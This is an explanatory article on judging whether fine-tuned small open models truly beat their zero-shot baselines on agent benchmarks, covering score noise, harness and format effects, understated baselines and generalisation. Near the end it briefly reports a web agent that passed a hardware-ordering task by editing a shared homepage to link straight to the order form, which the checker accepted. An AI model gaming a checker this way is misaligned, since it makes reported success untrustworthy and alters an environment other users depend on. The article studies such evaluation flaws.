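# Zero-shot and fine-tuned small open models on agent benchmarks: when a reported gain is larger than the noise

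## What is compared, and how a score is read

A language model works as an agent when software lets it take actions, such as looking up an order or running a command, and feeds the results back so that it can continue. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for an agent, and the usual score is the percentage it solves. A small open model has between a few hundred million and about 32 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters), which anyone can download. Research groups and companies often fine-tune such a model, or train it further, on agent data and report how much higher it scores than the version its developer released.

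Many reported gains are a few percentage points. A score can change by that much through chance alone, so a reader needs to know what the two scores being compared measure, and how precisely.

### One task from prompt to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of an agent run that shows every part of such a task. The benchmark simulates customer service, with a second language model playing the customer. In this run the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from an order he has received: a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home.

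The model under test, GPT-4o, starts from a prompt that contains the shop's policy and a list of tools, each of which is a function with named arguments. The policy allows only one exchange call per order, so the agent has to collect all the items before making it.

Rossi declines to give an email address and offers a name and postcode instead. The model then writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a function (here, one that finds a customer by name and postcode) and its arguments. A program reads the call, runs the function on the shop's database and adds the result, a customer ID, to the conversation. After reading the ID, the model writes a call for the order's details and then another for the keyboards in the catalogue. The full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting is out of stock, so Rossi accepts one with no backlight instead.

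The run goes wrong when the model calls the exchange function for the keyboard alone. The call succeeds, and the order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When Rossi brings up the thermostat, the model finds a suitable one in stock and calls the function again, but it returns an error because only delivered orders qualify for an exchange. The model passes the case to a human, and the run ends.

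The final check compares the database with the state it would be in if one call had exchanged both items. The two differ, so the task counts as failed. The score multiplies two values, each 0 or 1. The first is for whether the database matches, and the second is for whether the agent's replies contained all the information the customer needed, so the agent gets no partial credit for exchanging the keyboard. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation and notes that many different routes can count as correct, but that the score does not measure how efficient or pleasant the route was.

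The harness, or scaffold, is the program between the model and the database. It supplies the prompt and tools, runs the tool calls, returns the results and stops runs that go on too long (after 30 actions in τ-bench). The model only produces text, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the harness and model together as the system being tested. A before-and-after comparison must therefore keep the harness fixed to attribute a difference to training.

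Verdicts are sometimes wrong. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed runs and traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected. An agent can also pass when it should fail, for example when it returns an item without asking the customer to confirm. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) states the assumption behind every such score as an equation, in which the evaluator's verdict on a run equals the verdict of an expert who reads the whole record. When the evaluator's verdicts are wrong, the errors can differ between the two models in a comparison, because training may change which mistakes an agent makes.

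### The models, and what fine-tuning does to them

Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are two commonly used families of small open models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* puts Qwen3.8 27B (27 billion parameters) and Nanbeige4.3-33B (33 billion) at the top of their size class. Other companies also released small models in 2026. Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer runs local agents on a single consumer graphics card. Thinking Machines released the 26-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Mini in November, under a licence that allows commercial use and fine-tuning, according to Faisal (2026) in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five smaller models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

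Cost and privacy are two reasons to use models of this size instead of paying for access to much stronger ones. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that, after training, 8B and 14B models match or beat 32B models on tool-use benchmarks at a much lower cost per answer. In *Rethinking Scale*, Xinlin Wang (2026) describes regional banks and small funds that are not allowed to send sensitive data to an outside provider and cannot afford to run a large model themselves.

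Small models are less reliable as agents, though. Xinlin Wang tested 27 of them, nearly all under 10 billion parameters, on financial tasks. They gave a valid response in 99.67% of attempts when they simply answered a prompt, but in 79.92% when they worked as agents with tools. Models under 3 billion parameters often failed to write a tool call in the required format. Fine-tuning is meant to teach a model narrow, learnable skills such as formatting tool calls, although Wang considers it too expensive for many of the organisations in question.

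Fine-tuning can improve a model without raising its success rate. In *String*, Song, Kwak and Chang (2026) fine-tuned four open models to operate apps through a text interface. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 17 of 20 test tasks both before and after fine-tuning, but afterward it generated 52% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. That is a real improvement for someone who pays for computing time.

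Two methods of fine-tuning dominate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded agent runs, usually those of a stronger model. A developer collects runs, commonly discards the failures, and cuts each run into steps. At step $t$ the model receives the history $h_t$, which is the prompt and everything that followed it. Training raises the probability of the text $a_t$ that the recorded agent wrote next, by lowering the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ over all steps, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model's current weights. A good record of Rossi's case would contain one exchange call with two items in it, and the model would become more likely to write such a call in similar situations. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained agents with fewer than 10 million parameters on demonstrations from models of up to 30 billion, and some of the agents had higher success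 rates than the models they imitated. Those agents were trained from scratch, so they have no released version to serve as a baseline. One known problem with imitation is that the records seldom show how to recover from the trained model's own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, the harness runs its calls, and a checker returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the text of rewarded attempts more probable and the text of unrewarded ones less probable. A common version runs each task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the comparison provides no training signal, so tasks that are far too hard or too easy for the model contribute little. RL also needs an environment that can handle thousands of attempts. *Mock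 Worlds, Real Skills* met this need with synthetic tasks, simulated environments and rewards based on lists of criteria. *AgenticQwen* (2026), on small models for industrial tool use, used other Qwen models to write the data, simulate the environment and judge the results, and acknowledges that this may bias the results toward one model family. Developers often apply SFT first and then RL.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

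Papers on this subject use "zero-shot" in two senses. A released model is tested zero-shot if it has had no further training and the prompt contains no worked examples. (A few-shot prompt includes worked examples; *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) mostly used three.) A fine-tuned model is tested zero-shot if its fine-tuning data did not include the test environment.

The experiment by Song and colleagues involves both senses of "zero-shot". Their Qwen3.5-4B solved 12 of the 20 test tasks before fine-tuning and 14 after it. The first score is zero-shot because it comes from the released model. The fine-tuned model also worked zero-shot on some test apps, in the sense that they appeared nowhere in its training records. A sentence such as "the model reaches 70% zero-shot" could therefore have either meaning. In the comparison between released and fine-tuned models, "zero-shot" describes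 the released model, and its score is the zero-shot baseline.

Developers train a model in stages before releasing it. They first train it to continue text, which gives a base model, and then to follow instructions and, these days, to use tools. Qin and colleagues built their benchmark from multiple-choice and completion questions because base models do so badly on tasks with many turns. Ordinary agent benchmarks are designed for models that have been through both stages. A zero-shot baseline is therefore normally the score of a model that has already had a lot of training, possibly on tasks much like those in the benchmark.

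### From solved tasks to a score with an error

An evaluation run is one pass of one fixed model over every task in a benchmark. Each task is scored one or zero, and the average score is the success rate. Some of the scores will change if the run is repeated, because a model normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. In τ-bench, the simulated customer's wording changes too. Researchers want to know pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate for that task is $c/n$, with $n = 1$ for a single evaluation run. Yao and colleagues made at least three attempts per task for their main results on τ-bench, and *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* averaged four attempts per task on its successor, τ²-bench.

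Alibaba's Qwen team lists scores on that successor of 79.1 for the 9B version of Qwen3.5 and 79.9 for the 4B version. The 4B model scores higher at less than half the size, but judging whether it is the better agent requires an estimate of how far off each score could be.

Two terms from statistics supply it. A standard deviation is the typical distance of single results from their mean. A standard error is the typical distance of an estimate from the value it estimates. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a randomly chosen task, single results (ones and zeros) have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average of $N$ independent results varies less, by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so the standard error of a success rate is

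$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The true success rate $p$ is unknown, so the observed success rate is used in its place, as in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. For a model that solves half of its tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 400.

Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks, so a score has an error even if the model gives the same answers every time. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that never change their answers, one right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. The number of correct answers still has a standard deviation of 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is very weak evidence of which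 model would do better on the next set.

A comparison involves two scores, and both can be off. When their errors are independent, the squares of the standard errors add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}$$

The simple formula treats the two models' results as independent, but the released and fine-tuned models usually face the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones. In that case, Miller recommends working from the task-by-task differences, which generally gives a smaller standard error. This requires both models' results on every task, and many papers print only the totals. A reader can still use the simple formula if a paper gives the two success rates and the number of tasks.

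Both formulas also treat the two models as fixed, so they don't account for the randomness in fine-tuning. A number called the training seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. Repeating the same recipe with a new seed produces a different model, which can have a different pass@1.

Suppose a released model solves 24 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, and 27 after fine-tuning. The standard error of the first score is $\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76 / 100}$, or 4.3 percentage points, and that of the second is $\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.73 / 100}$, or 4.4 points. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{4.3^2 + 4.4^2}$, or about 6 points, which is twice the 3-point gain. It would not be surprising if the released model, without fine-tuning, solved 27 of another 100 tasks of the same kind.

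## What the zero-shot baseline measures

The standard error describes how much a score can vary by chance when the model, harness and settings stay the same. Changing only the harness or settings can move a released model's score much further. To solve a task, an agent must work out what to do and express it in a form the harness accepts, within limits on text and time. A benchmark counts a failure at either as a failed task, so the zero-shot baseline measures both abilities together. Fine-tuning on runs recorded in one harness teaches a model to use that harness, which can account for some or all of a gain.

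### How a model fails without being wrong

A tool call with a missing bracket or an argument name the tool doesn't accept may not run. A long run can exceed the context limit, the amount of text the model can process at once. The parser, the part of the harness that extracts the call or answer from the model's text, may search the wrong part of it. Decoding settings, which control how the model samples each token, also matter. A high temperature, for instance, makes unlikely tokens more common, including ones that break the format.

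Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose that a model would solve a share $s$ of the tasks if all its calls were well formed, that each call is well formed with probability $q$, and that the harness ends a run at the first malformed call. If every task takes $n$ calls, the score is

$$\text{score} = s \, q^{\,n}$$

With $s = 0.40$ and $n = 30$, the model scores 22% if 98% of its calls are well formed and 39% if 99.9% are. Training that improved only the format would therefore raise the score by 17 points. Many harnesses let a model retry after a malformed call, which reduces this effect, although retries use context and time.

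In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a gain comes from format, using multiple-choice questions instead of agent tasks. Lyu gave the same questions to released 7B models and to versions of them that other researchers had trained by RL. The RL training was mostly on mathematics, and the questions were on other subjects. Scoring programs often look for the final answer inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it, the convention in mathematics. On one question, both models correctly chose option B, but the model without RL training wrote its answer in an ordinary sentence, so a program that reads only boxes marked it wrong.

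Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with programs copied from public code and then with one that accepts an answer in a box or in the text. The average gain from RL across four pairs of models fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from formatting. That share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a box, and 77% when other language models graded the answers instead of Lyu's program. Box-only programs showed almost no format gain on mathematics problems, where both models already boxed nearly all their answers. The format gain was also small for a 32B pair trained with another recipe, in which the untrained model used the box when asked. How much of a gain comes from formatting depends on how well the model follows the format before training, which a researcher can check by reading its outputs.

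Time limits can have a similar effect on agents. OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project that builds training data for agents, analysed one of its RL runs on an 8B model already trained with SFT. The success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 19% to 33%, but among attempts that ended without an error or a timeout, it fell from 65% to 54%. These figures imply that the share of attempts the agent completed rose from about 29% to 61%. The project attributes the fall to the newly completed attempts being on harder tasks. Much of the overall gain came from finishing more attempts, which is useful in practice but is a different skill from fixing the code correctly.

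### Several baselines for Qwen3-8B

The same project has published very different baselines for one released model, Qwen3-8B, on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks, in each of which the agent must fix a bug in a Python codebase. The December 2025 model card for the project's first release, OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-Agent-v1*, lists 0.7% for Qwen3-8B and 15.7% for the model the project trained from it. The project reported new measurements of Qwen3-8B in June 2026.

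| Date | Tasks | Harness | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, number of tasks not given | Terminus-2 | 0.7% |
| June 2026 | subset of 100 | Terminus-2 | 5.3% |
| June 2026 | subset of 100 | best of those tried | 13.7% |
| June 2026 | all 500 | best of those tried | 13.2% |

Terminus-2 is a harness in which the agent works through a command line. For the best score, the project also ran each released model with its developers' preferred harness and settings. The scores of 5.3% and 13.7% come from the same 100 tasks, so the 8.4-point difference is due mainly to the harness and its settings. The choice of tasks made little difference here, since going from 100 to all 500 changed the best score by half a point.

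The difference between 0.7% and 5.3% is harder to explain, since both scores come from Terminus-2. The December card doesn't give the number of runs, the standard error or the time limit. Since 0.7% of 500 tasks is 3.5 tasks, the score must be an average over several runs or come from a subset. By June the project was doubling the benchmark's time limits for 8B models and multiplying them by 16 for 32B models, up to two hours, because slower models run out of time on tasks that faster ones finish. The change in time limits may account for part of the difference.

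The baselines span 13 points from lowest to highest, and many reported gains are smaller than that. The project's best 32B model leads the strongest earlier model trained on open data by 3.9 points on an average of seven benchmarks, and RL added 5.4 points to the project's best 8B model on SWE-bench Verified. The 8B model's total gain over Qwen3-8B is larger than the span. It solves 31.9% of the 500 tasks, 18.7 points above the highest baseline for the full set.

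The December model's gain doesn't hold up as well. On the original card it was 15 points, from 0.7% to 15.7%. In the June measurements on all 500 tasks, the trained model scored 14.0% and Qwen3-8B, in its best harness, scored 13.2%. The trained model might also do better in a harness the project did not try. Still, on this benchmark, running Qwen3-8B in a different harness could produce nearly all of the original gain. On the average of seven benchmarks, the trained model kept a lead of about 6 points, 16.4% against 10.2%, so the training did more than teach it to use Terminus-2.

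Qwen3-32B's reported score rises even more, from 5.7% on the December card to 26.7% on the 100-task subset in a later card, OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent-32B*. Both cards list Terminus-2 as the harness, but the project's full results list OpenHands for another of the later card's Qwen3-32B scores. The harness label for the 26.7% may also be wrong, but a reader who relied on the two cards would conclude that only the task set had changed.

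### Published scores and other people's harnesses

Developers usually test a model in their own harness, and other people may get much lower scores from the same weights. Devstral Small 2, a 24B coding model from Mistral, has a published score of 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified but scores 56.4% in the leaderboard's open-source harness. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) investigates a similar problem with gpt-oss-20b, for which OpenAI published a score of 60.7% without disclosing the harness or the tools. The leaderboard had no entry for that model, but the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 26% there, against a published 62.4%.

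The larger model's logs showed that it had called `apply_patch`, a tool for editing files, 860 times, although the harness had not defined one. Mavrin suspected a habit from training and looked for others by giving the smaller model prompts with no tools defined and recording what it tried to call. When asked to explore a project, the smaller model called a directory-listing tool in 29.4% of attempts when the tool was undefined and in 98.6% when it was defined. It used the tools reliably only when their definitions were in the system message, the standing instructions at the very start.

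Mavrin then wrote a harness with these tools and the model's native message format, and gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56.2% to 64.8%. At a lower reasoning setting it scored 53.3%, against a published 53.2%. The harness allowed up to ten retries of a malformed call, and at the higher setting Mavrin also repeated runs that had overflowed the context until they produced a final message. The lower-setting result is cleaner because it did not depend on those repeats.

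Anyone who fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b in the leaderboard's harness would start from 26% and could gain up to 36 points just by recovering the published score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that harnesses matter most for weaker models, and that changing the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one.

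Scores of fine-tuned models can be just as hard to reproduce. OpenSWE-32B, a fine-tuned model, has a published score of 62.4% on the full benchmark, but OpenThoughts-Agent measured 44.0% on its own 100-task subset, even with a harness configuration supplied by the model's developers. The two task sets differ, and the project could not explain the rest of the gap. A mismatch that lowers the fine-tuned model's score would understate the gain from fine-tuning, whereas one that lowers the released model's score exaggerates it.

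### Baselines near zero

A floor effect occurs when a benchmark is so hard that weak models all score close to zero, even if some are much better than others. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the December card lists 0.0% for Qwen3-8B and 4.9% for the trained model.

The usual formula gives a score of zero a standard error of zero, which would mean that the model can never solve such a task. A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate could be without making the result implausible. If a model has probability $p$ of success on each of $N$ independent attempts, it fails them all with probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

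$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 89 attempts, the approximation gives an upper bound of 3.4% (the exact value is 3.3%). The true gain could be as small as 1.5 points, even if the trained model's 4.9% were exact. The project seems to have averaged several runs, since no whole number of solved tasks out of 89 comes to 4.9%. Repeated runs lower the bound, but by less than the same number of new tasks would, because a model tends to fail the same tasks again.

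In June the project measured 1.5% for Qwen3-8B on this benchmark in Terminus-2, and 2.2% in its best harness. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would fail all 89 tasks in about one run out of four, so we can learn very little about a model from a score of zero. Reporting gains as ratios makes the problem worse. For example, going from 0.7% to 15.7% on SWE-bench Verified is a 22-fold improvement, while going from 13.2% to 14.0% is a 6% improvement.

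Scores near the floor also hide differences between models. Two other small models in the project's results, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, both score 0.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent-LM-7B solves 16.2% of the tasks and OpenThinker3-7B solves 0.4%.

A model that almost never succeeds also gets little reward to learn from during RL. When the project applied RL directly to Qwen3-8B, the score on the 100 SWE-bench tasks fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. After a short stage of SFT, RL raised the score from 23.7% to 35.7%. SFT makes the model succeed often enough for RL to work, and a large part of what it teaches may be how to use the harness.

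### When more than the training changes

Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, tested two small open models on sorting software bug reports into four severity levels (critical, major, minor and trivial). They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines the share of a class's reports that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, then averages the result over the four classes. Fine-tuning on 16,000 labelled reports raised macro-F1 from 0.305 to 0.526 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.321 to 0.485 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Both gains are far larger than the evaluation noise for a test set of 2,000 reports.

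The gains over the zero-shot baseline cannot be attributed to training, because the two conditions differed in other ways. The zero-shot scores came from checkpoints (saved versions of a model) already trained to follow instructions, while fine-tuning started from the base checkpoints. The prompts had the same wording, but only the zero-shot models received it inside a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The two conditions also used different software to run the models. The zero-shot models could write up to 150 tokens and the fine-tuned ones 32, with a penalty for repetition. For Llama 3, the quantisation (how the weights are rounded to save memory) also differed.

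The parser recorded "minor" whenever it found none of the four labels in a response. It recorded that label for zero-shot Llama 3 on 1,276 of the 2,000 reports and for Qwen 2.5 on 1,353, although only 491 were actually minor. The models may have labeled most bugs minor, or they may have written answers that the parser could not read. Kanatov and colleagues did not keep the raw responses, so nobody can check. By contrast, Lyu could separate format from ability, but only because both models' outputs were still available to rescore.

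They propose a cleaner test, which they have not run. It puts the same checkpoint through four conditions and reports separately how many of its outputs are valid:

1. zero-shot, with no restriction on the output;
2. zero-shot, with the output restricted to the four labels;
3. few-shot, with the same restriction;
4. fine-tuned, with the same restriction.

The difference between conditions 1 and 2 shows how much unusable output lowers the score. Condition 3 adds the effect of a few worked examples, without any change to the weights. Any further gain in condition 4 is the best estimate of what fine-tuning contributes, though it rests on a single training run unless someone repeats the training with other seeds.

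An agent's output is harder to restrict than a choice among four labels. Software can force a model to write tool calls with valid syntax and existing tool names, but it cannot ensure that a call has sensible arguments or is made at the right time. An agent version of condition 2 would therefore also need the model's native message format, the tools it expects, and enough context and time. For condition 3, the prompt could include the record of a successful run on a different task.

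Format errors may well lower agents' scores more than classifiers' scores. If a test set has four classes of about equal size, a parser that falls back on one label is right about a quarter of the time by chance. In an agent task like exchanging Yusuf Rossi's keyboard and thermostat, a call that never runs leaves the database unchanged, so the attempt fails.

The zero-shot baselines in the study were also low in absolute terms. Six classifiers based on word counts, which need far less compute than a language model, scored between 0.430 and 0.489, well above both zero-shot models. CodeBERT, a fine-tuned model with about 125 million parameters, scored 0.518, which is statistically indistinguishable from fine-tuned Llama 3. A gain of 0.22 over the zero-shot baseline therefore doesn't show that an 8B model was worth training for this task.

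### Understated baselines

Researchers have a reason to spend more effort on the model they trained than on the baseline. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning, some of which had reported gains from random rewards or from training on a single example. In most of them, the reported score before RL was well below the score Qwen had published for the same model, or below other standardised evaluations. The LessWrong version of their essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, adds that in several cases the score after RL was lower than the score the original model gets when evaluated correctly. According to the essay, better answer parsing, the recommended temperature and a few worked examples could have produced the same improvement without training.

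Comparing scores between papers can also mislead, because a developer's published score may come from a favourable setup. The independent evaluations make this less likely to explain the whole gap, and Lyu's result shows that one of the suspected causes can have a very large effect. Papers in other fields also understate their baselines. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than conventional numerical methods, and 60 of them understated how well the conventional methods perform.

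One objection is that a baseline improved in this way is no longer a baseline. Someone who tries twenty prompts and keeps the best has fitted the prompt to the tasks, much as training fits the weights. Worked examples are effectively training data. Epoch AI warns that adapting the harness to each model risks optimising for the benchmark itself and makes models harder to compare. Many users will also run a model in whatever harness they already have and get the low score.

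The objection is sound when the adjustments depend on the test results, as they do when someone chooses the best of several harnesses by their scores on the test tasks. That choice probably makes the 13.2% for Qwen3-8B slightly too high. But the temperature and message format that a developer recommends are known before anyone runs the benchmark, and a baseline that ignores them measures a faulty setup. Prompt tuning on separate practice tasks is an intermediate case. It takes fewer resources than fine-tuning and is an alternative to it, so it belongs in the comparison as a separate entry, and the fine-tuned model should get the same number of tries.

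The fine-tuned model has often been trained on thousands of runs in the harness that the test uses, while the released model has not been trained in it. A before-and-after comparison must use the same harness for both models, so the fine-tuned model keeps this advantage. For a company committed to one harness, the advantage is part of what it pays for, and the released model's score in that harness is the right baseline. A claim that training made the model better at repairing software needs a second comparison, in a harness that suits the released model.

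## What counts as generalisation to new agent tasks

With a sound baseline and a shared harness, a reader can attribute a gain to training, but how far the gain extends depends on how the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Researchers use "generalisation" both for tasks where only a customer's name is new and for tasks where the tools, rules and subject are all new, so equal gains in two papers can be very different achievements.

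### Four ways a task can be new

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on recorded exchanges in the online shop from Yusuf Rossi's case. The test tasks could differ from those records in any of these ways:

| What is new | Example | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| The instance (a held-out goal) | Another customer exchanges other items | The model carries out a trained procedure reliably when the details change |
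| The task, in a trained environment (a held-out task) | A customer changes a delivery address, which never happened in training | The model learned something reusable about this shop's tools and rules |
| The environment or tools | A customer of an airline changes a flight | The model learned habits that work outside the shop, such as checking a record before changing it |
| The wording or interface of a trained task | The exchange function has another name, or the tools appear in another order | The model's success does not depend on the exact text it saw in training |

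The kind of generalisation that matters depends on the claim. A company that wants a model to process exchanges in its own shop needs little more than a gain on new instances. A claim that training produced a better agent requires a gain in new environments. Altered wording is a smaller change than a new environment, but it is a good check for memorisation, because a model that has learned the task should perform almost as well when the wording changes.

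Whether a test item is a new task or a new instance of a trained task depends partly on how tasks are named. If training covered sorting a list of laptops, sorting a list of repair requests could count as either. Readers need the lists of training and test tasks to judge, and many papers don't include them. "New" also means only that the task was absent from the fine-tuning data, since the released model's earlier training may already have included a public environment.

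### New goals and new tasks on the web

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, tested new instances and new tasks separately and gave standard errors for both. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to operate websites. One benchmark, MiniWoB++, has short exercises on a single page, such as picking a date. The other, WorkArena, has longer tasks in business software, such as filling in forms and ordering equipment. The agent reads a text version of the page and responds with actions such as clicking a button or filling in a field.

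A larger model (Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B) attempted the training tasks, and the researchers trained the small model on its successful runs with SFT. They saved copies of the small model at several points during SFT and continued training each copy with RL on its own attempts. For Llama, they used a version of RL that compares each attempt with others in a group. For Qwen, they used a simpler method that trains the model to imitate only its own successful attempts, because they found it more stable.

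The outcome depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Vattikonda and colleagues ran 1,370 training configurations with random combinations of ten settings. Repeating each one with several seeds would have taken too much compute, so they used the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data already collected. They drew runs at random with replacement 1,000 times, noting the highest-scoring run each time. A value that appears in the winning run in most draws is probably a good choice. A decoding temperature of 0.25 won consistently, but the best value of several other settings depended on how much SFT came first. The researchers acknowledge that the bootstrap cannot find a good configuration that the random search never tried.

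A goal is a task with a particular seed, which fixes the task's details. Held-out goals are new seeds of trained tasks, and held-out tasks did not occur in training. The table gives success rates in percent with their standard errors. The last column gives the difference between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL, and divides it by the standard error of a difference between independent scores.

| Model and benchmark | Test | Released | SFT | SFT + RL | Added by RL |
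|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MiniWoB++ | new goals | 29.5 ± 2.3 | 55.2 ± 2.5 | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 12.0 (3.7 SE) |
| Llama, MiniWoB++ | new tasks | 36.4 ± 2.4 | 56.7 ± 2.5 | 63.3 ± 2.2 | 6.6 (2.0 SE) |
| Llama, WorkArena | new goals | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 28.4 ± 2.0 | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 7.0 (2.4 SE) |
| Llama, WorkArena | new tasks | 4.2 ± 1.2 | 26.4 ± 2.0 | 28.8 ± 2.0 | 2.4 (0.8 SE) |
| Qwen, MiniWoB++ | new goals | 32.8 ± 3.3 | 57.0 ± 3.5 | 65.0 ± 3.4 | 8.0 (1.6 SE) |
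| Qwen, MiniWoB++ | new tasks | 37.0 ± 3.4 | 56.5 ± 3.5 | 61.5 ± 3.4 | 5.0 (1.0 SE) |
| Qwen, WorkArena | new goals | 5.2 ± 2.2 | 25.0 ± 4.3 | 32.5 ± 3.3 | 7.5 (1.4 SE) |
| Qwen, WorkArena | new tasks | 10.0 ± 3.8 | 21.0 ± 4.1 | 25.0 ± 3.1 | 4.0 (0.8 SE) |

Training as a whole raised Llama's score on WorkArena's held-out tasks from 4.2% to 28.8%. The standard error of this 24.6-point gain is $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 2.0^2}$, or 2.3 points, so the gain is more than ten standard errors. SFT alone accounts for 22.2 of the 24.6 points.

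The case for adding RL is weaker. Vattikonda and colleagues write that the combination "consistently outperforms either approach alone" on both benchmarks. On WorkArena's held-out tasks, however, RL added less than one standard error for either model, and across the whole table only three of the eight differences, all for Llama, reach about two standard errors.

Still, all eight differences are positive, though they come from only four pairs of trained models, each scored once on held-out goals and once on held-out tasks. If RL made no difference, four positive results out of four would happen by chance one time in 16. On average, RL added 8.6 points on held-out goals and 4.5 points on held-out tasks, each with a standard error of about 2.1. The scores therefore support the claim that RL after SFT helps on average, more clearly for new goals than for new tasks, but they don't establish that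 it helps each model on each benchmark. The scores also come from the best training runs, and selecting those runs can inflate them. However, the models faced the same tasks, so a paired test might have separated them more clearly than these totals can.

### How new the held-out tasks were

The appendix lists 24 WorkArena tasks for training and seven for testing, with ten goals for each test task. The list may not be exact, because the body of the paper gives a total of 33 tasks, but the commercial models' standard errors on the held-out tasks are consistent with 70 attempts. Each test task is worth 14.3 points, so Llama's gain of 24.6 points is less than it would gain by going from never solving two of the tasks to always solving them.

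The trained Llama model's standard error of 2.0 points is consistent with about 500 independent attempts, which means many attempts at the same few goals. This makes the estimated success rate on these seven tasks quite precise. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would do on business software in general, because another seven tasks could have been much easier or harder.

Six of the seven test tasks also resemble trained ones, judging by their names. The model trained on ordering a sales laptop and a standard laptop, among other devices, and is tested on ordering a developer laptop. It trained on sorting five kinds of list and is tested on a sixth. Only impersonation, in which the agent acts as another user of the system, has no obvious counterpart. The MiniWoB++ split has similar pairs. For example, the default, medium and hard versions of one tab exercise are in training, and the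 easy version is in the test. Most of these held-out tasks are close to new instances of trained tasks, although Vattikonda and colleagues describe held-out tasks as a test of whether skills transfer to "entirely new situations".

Absolute scores at different levels of generalisation are not comparable, because one test may be easier than another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers did not train, scored 52.5% on WorkArena's held-out goals and 70.0% on its held-out tasks. If a fine-tuned model had produced those scores, a reader might have concluded that it generalised better to new tasks than to familiar ones. Comparing each model with its own baseline on the same test avoids this mistake.

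Some successes were also doubtful. In a hardware-ordering task, one agent edited its homepage to link directly to the order form instead of finding the form in the catalogue, and the checker accepted the result. The edit stayed in place for other agents, which sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Agents given the same task could therefore face different pages.

### Transfer to new environments

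Performance can drop very steeply from familiar to unfamiliar environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a text version of Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). They averaged test scores over eight attempts per task.

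Gains were large within the training environment. The 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks went from 17.4% to 77.5% on the harder ones. Averaged over the five environments, training in one raised scores there by 51 points for the 3B model and 41 points for the 7B model, and raised scores in the other four by an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points.

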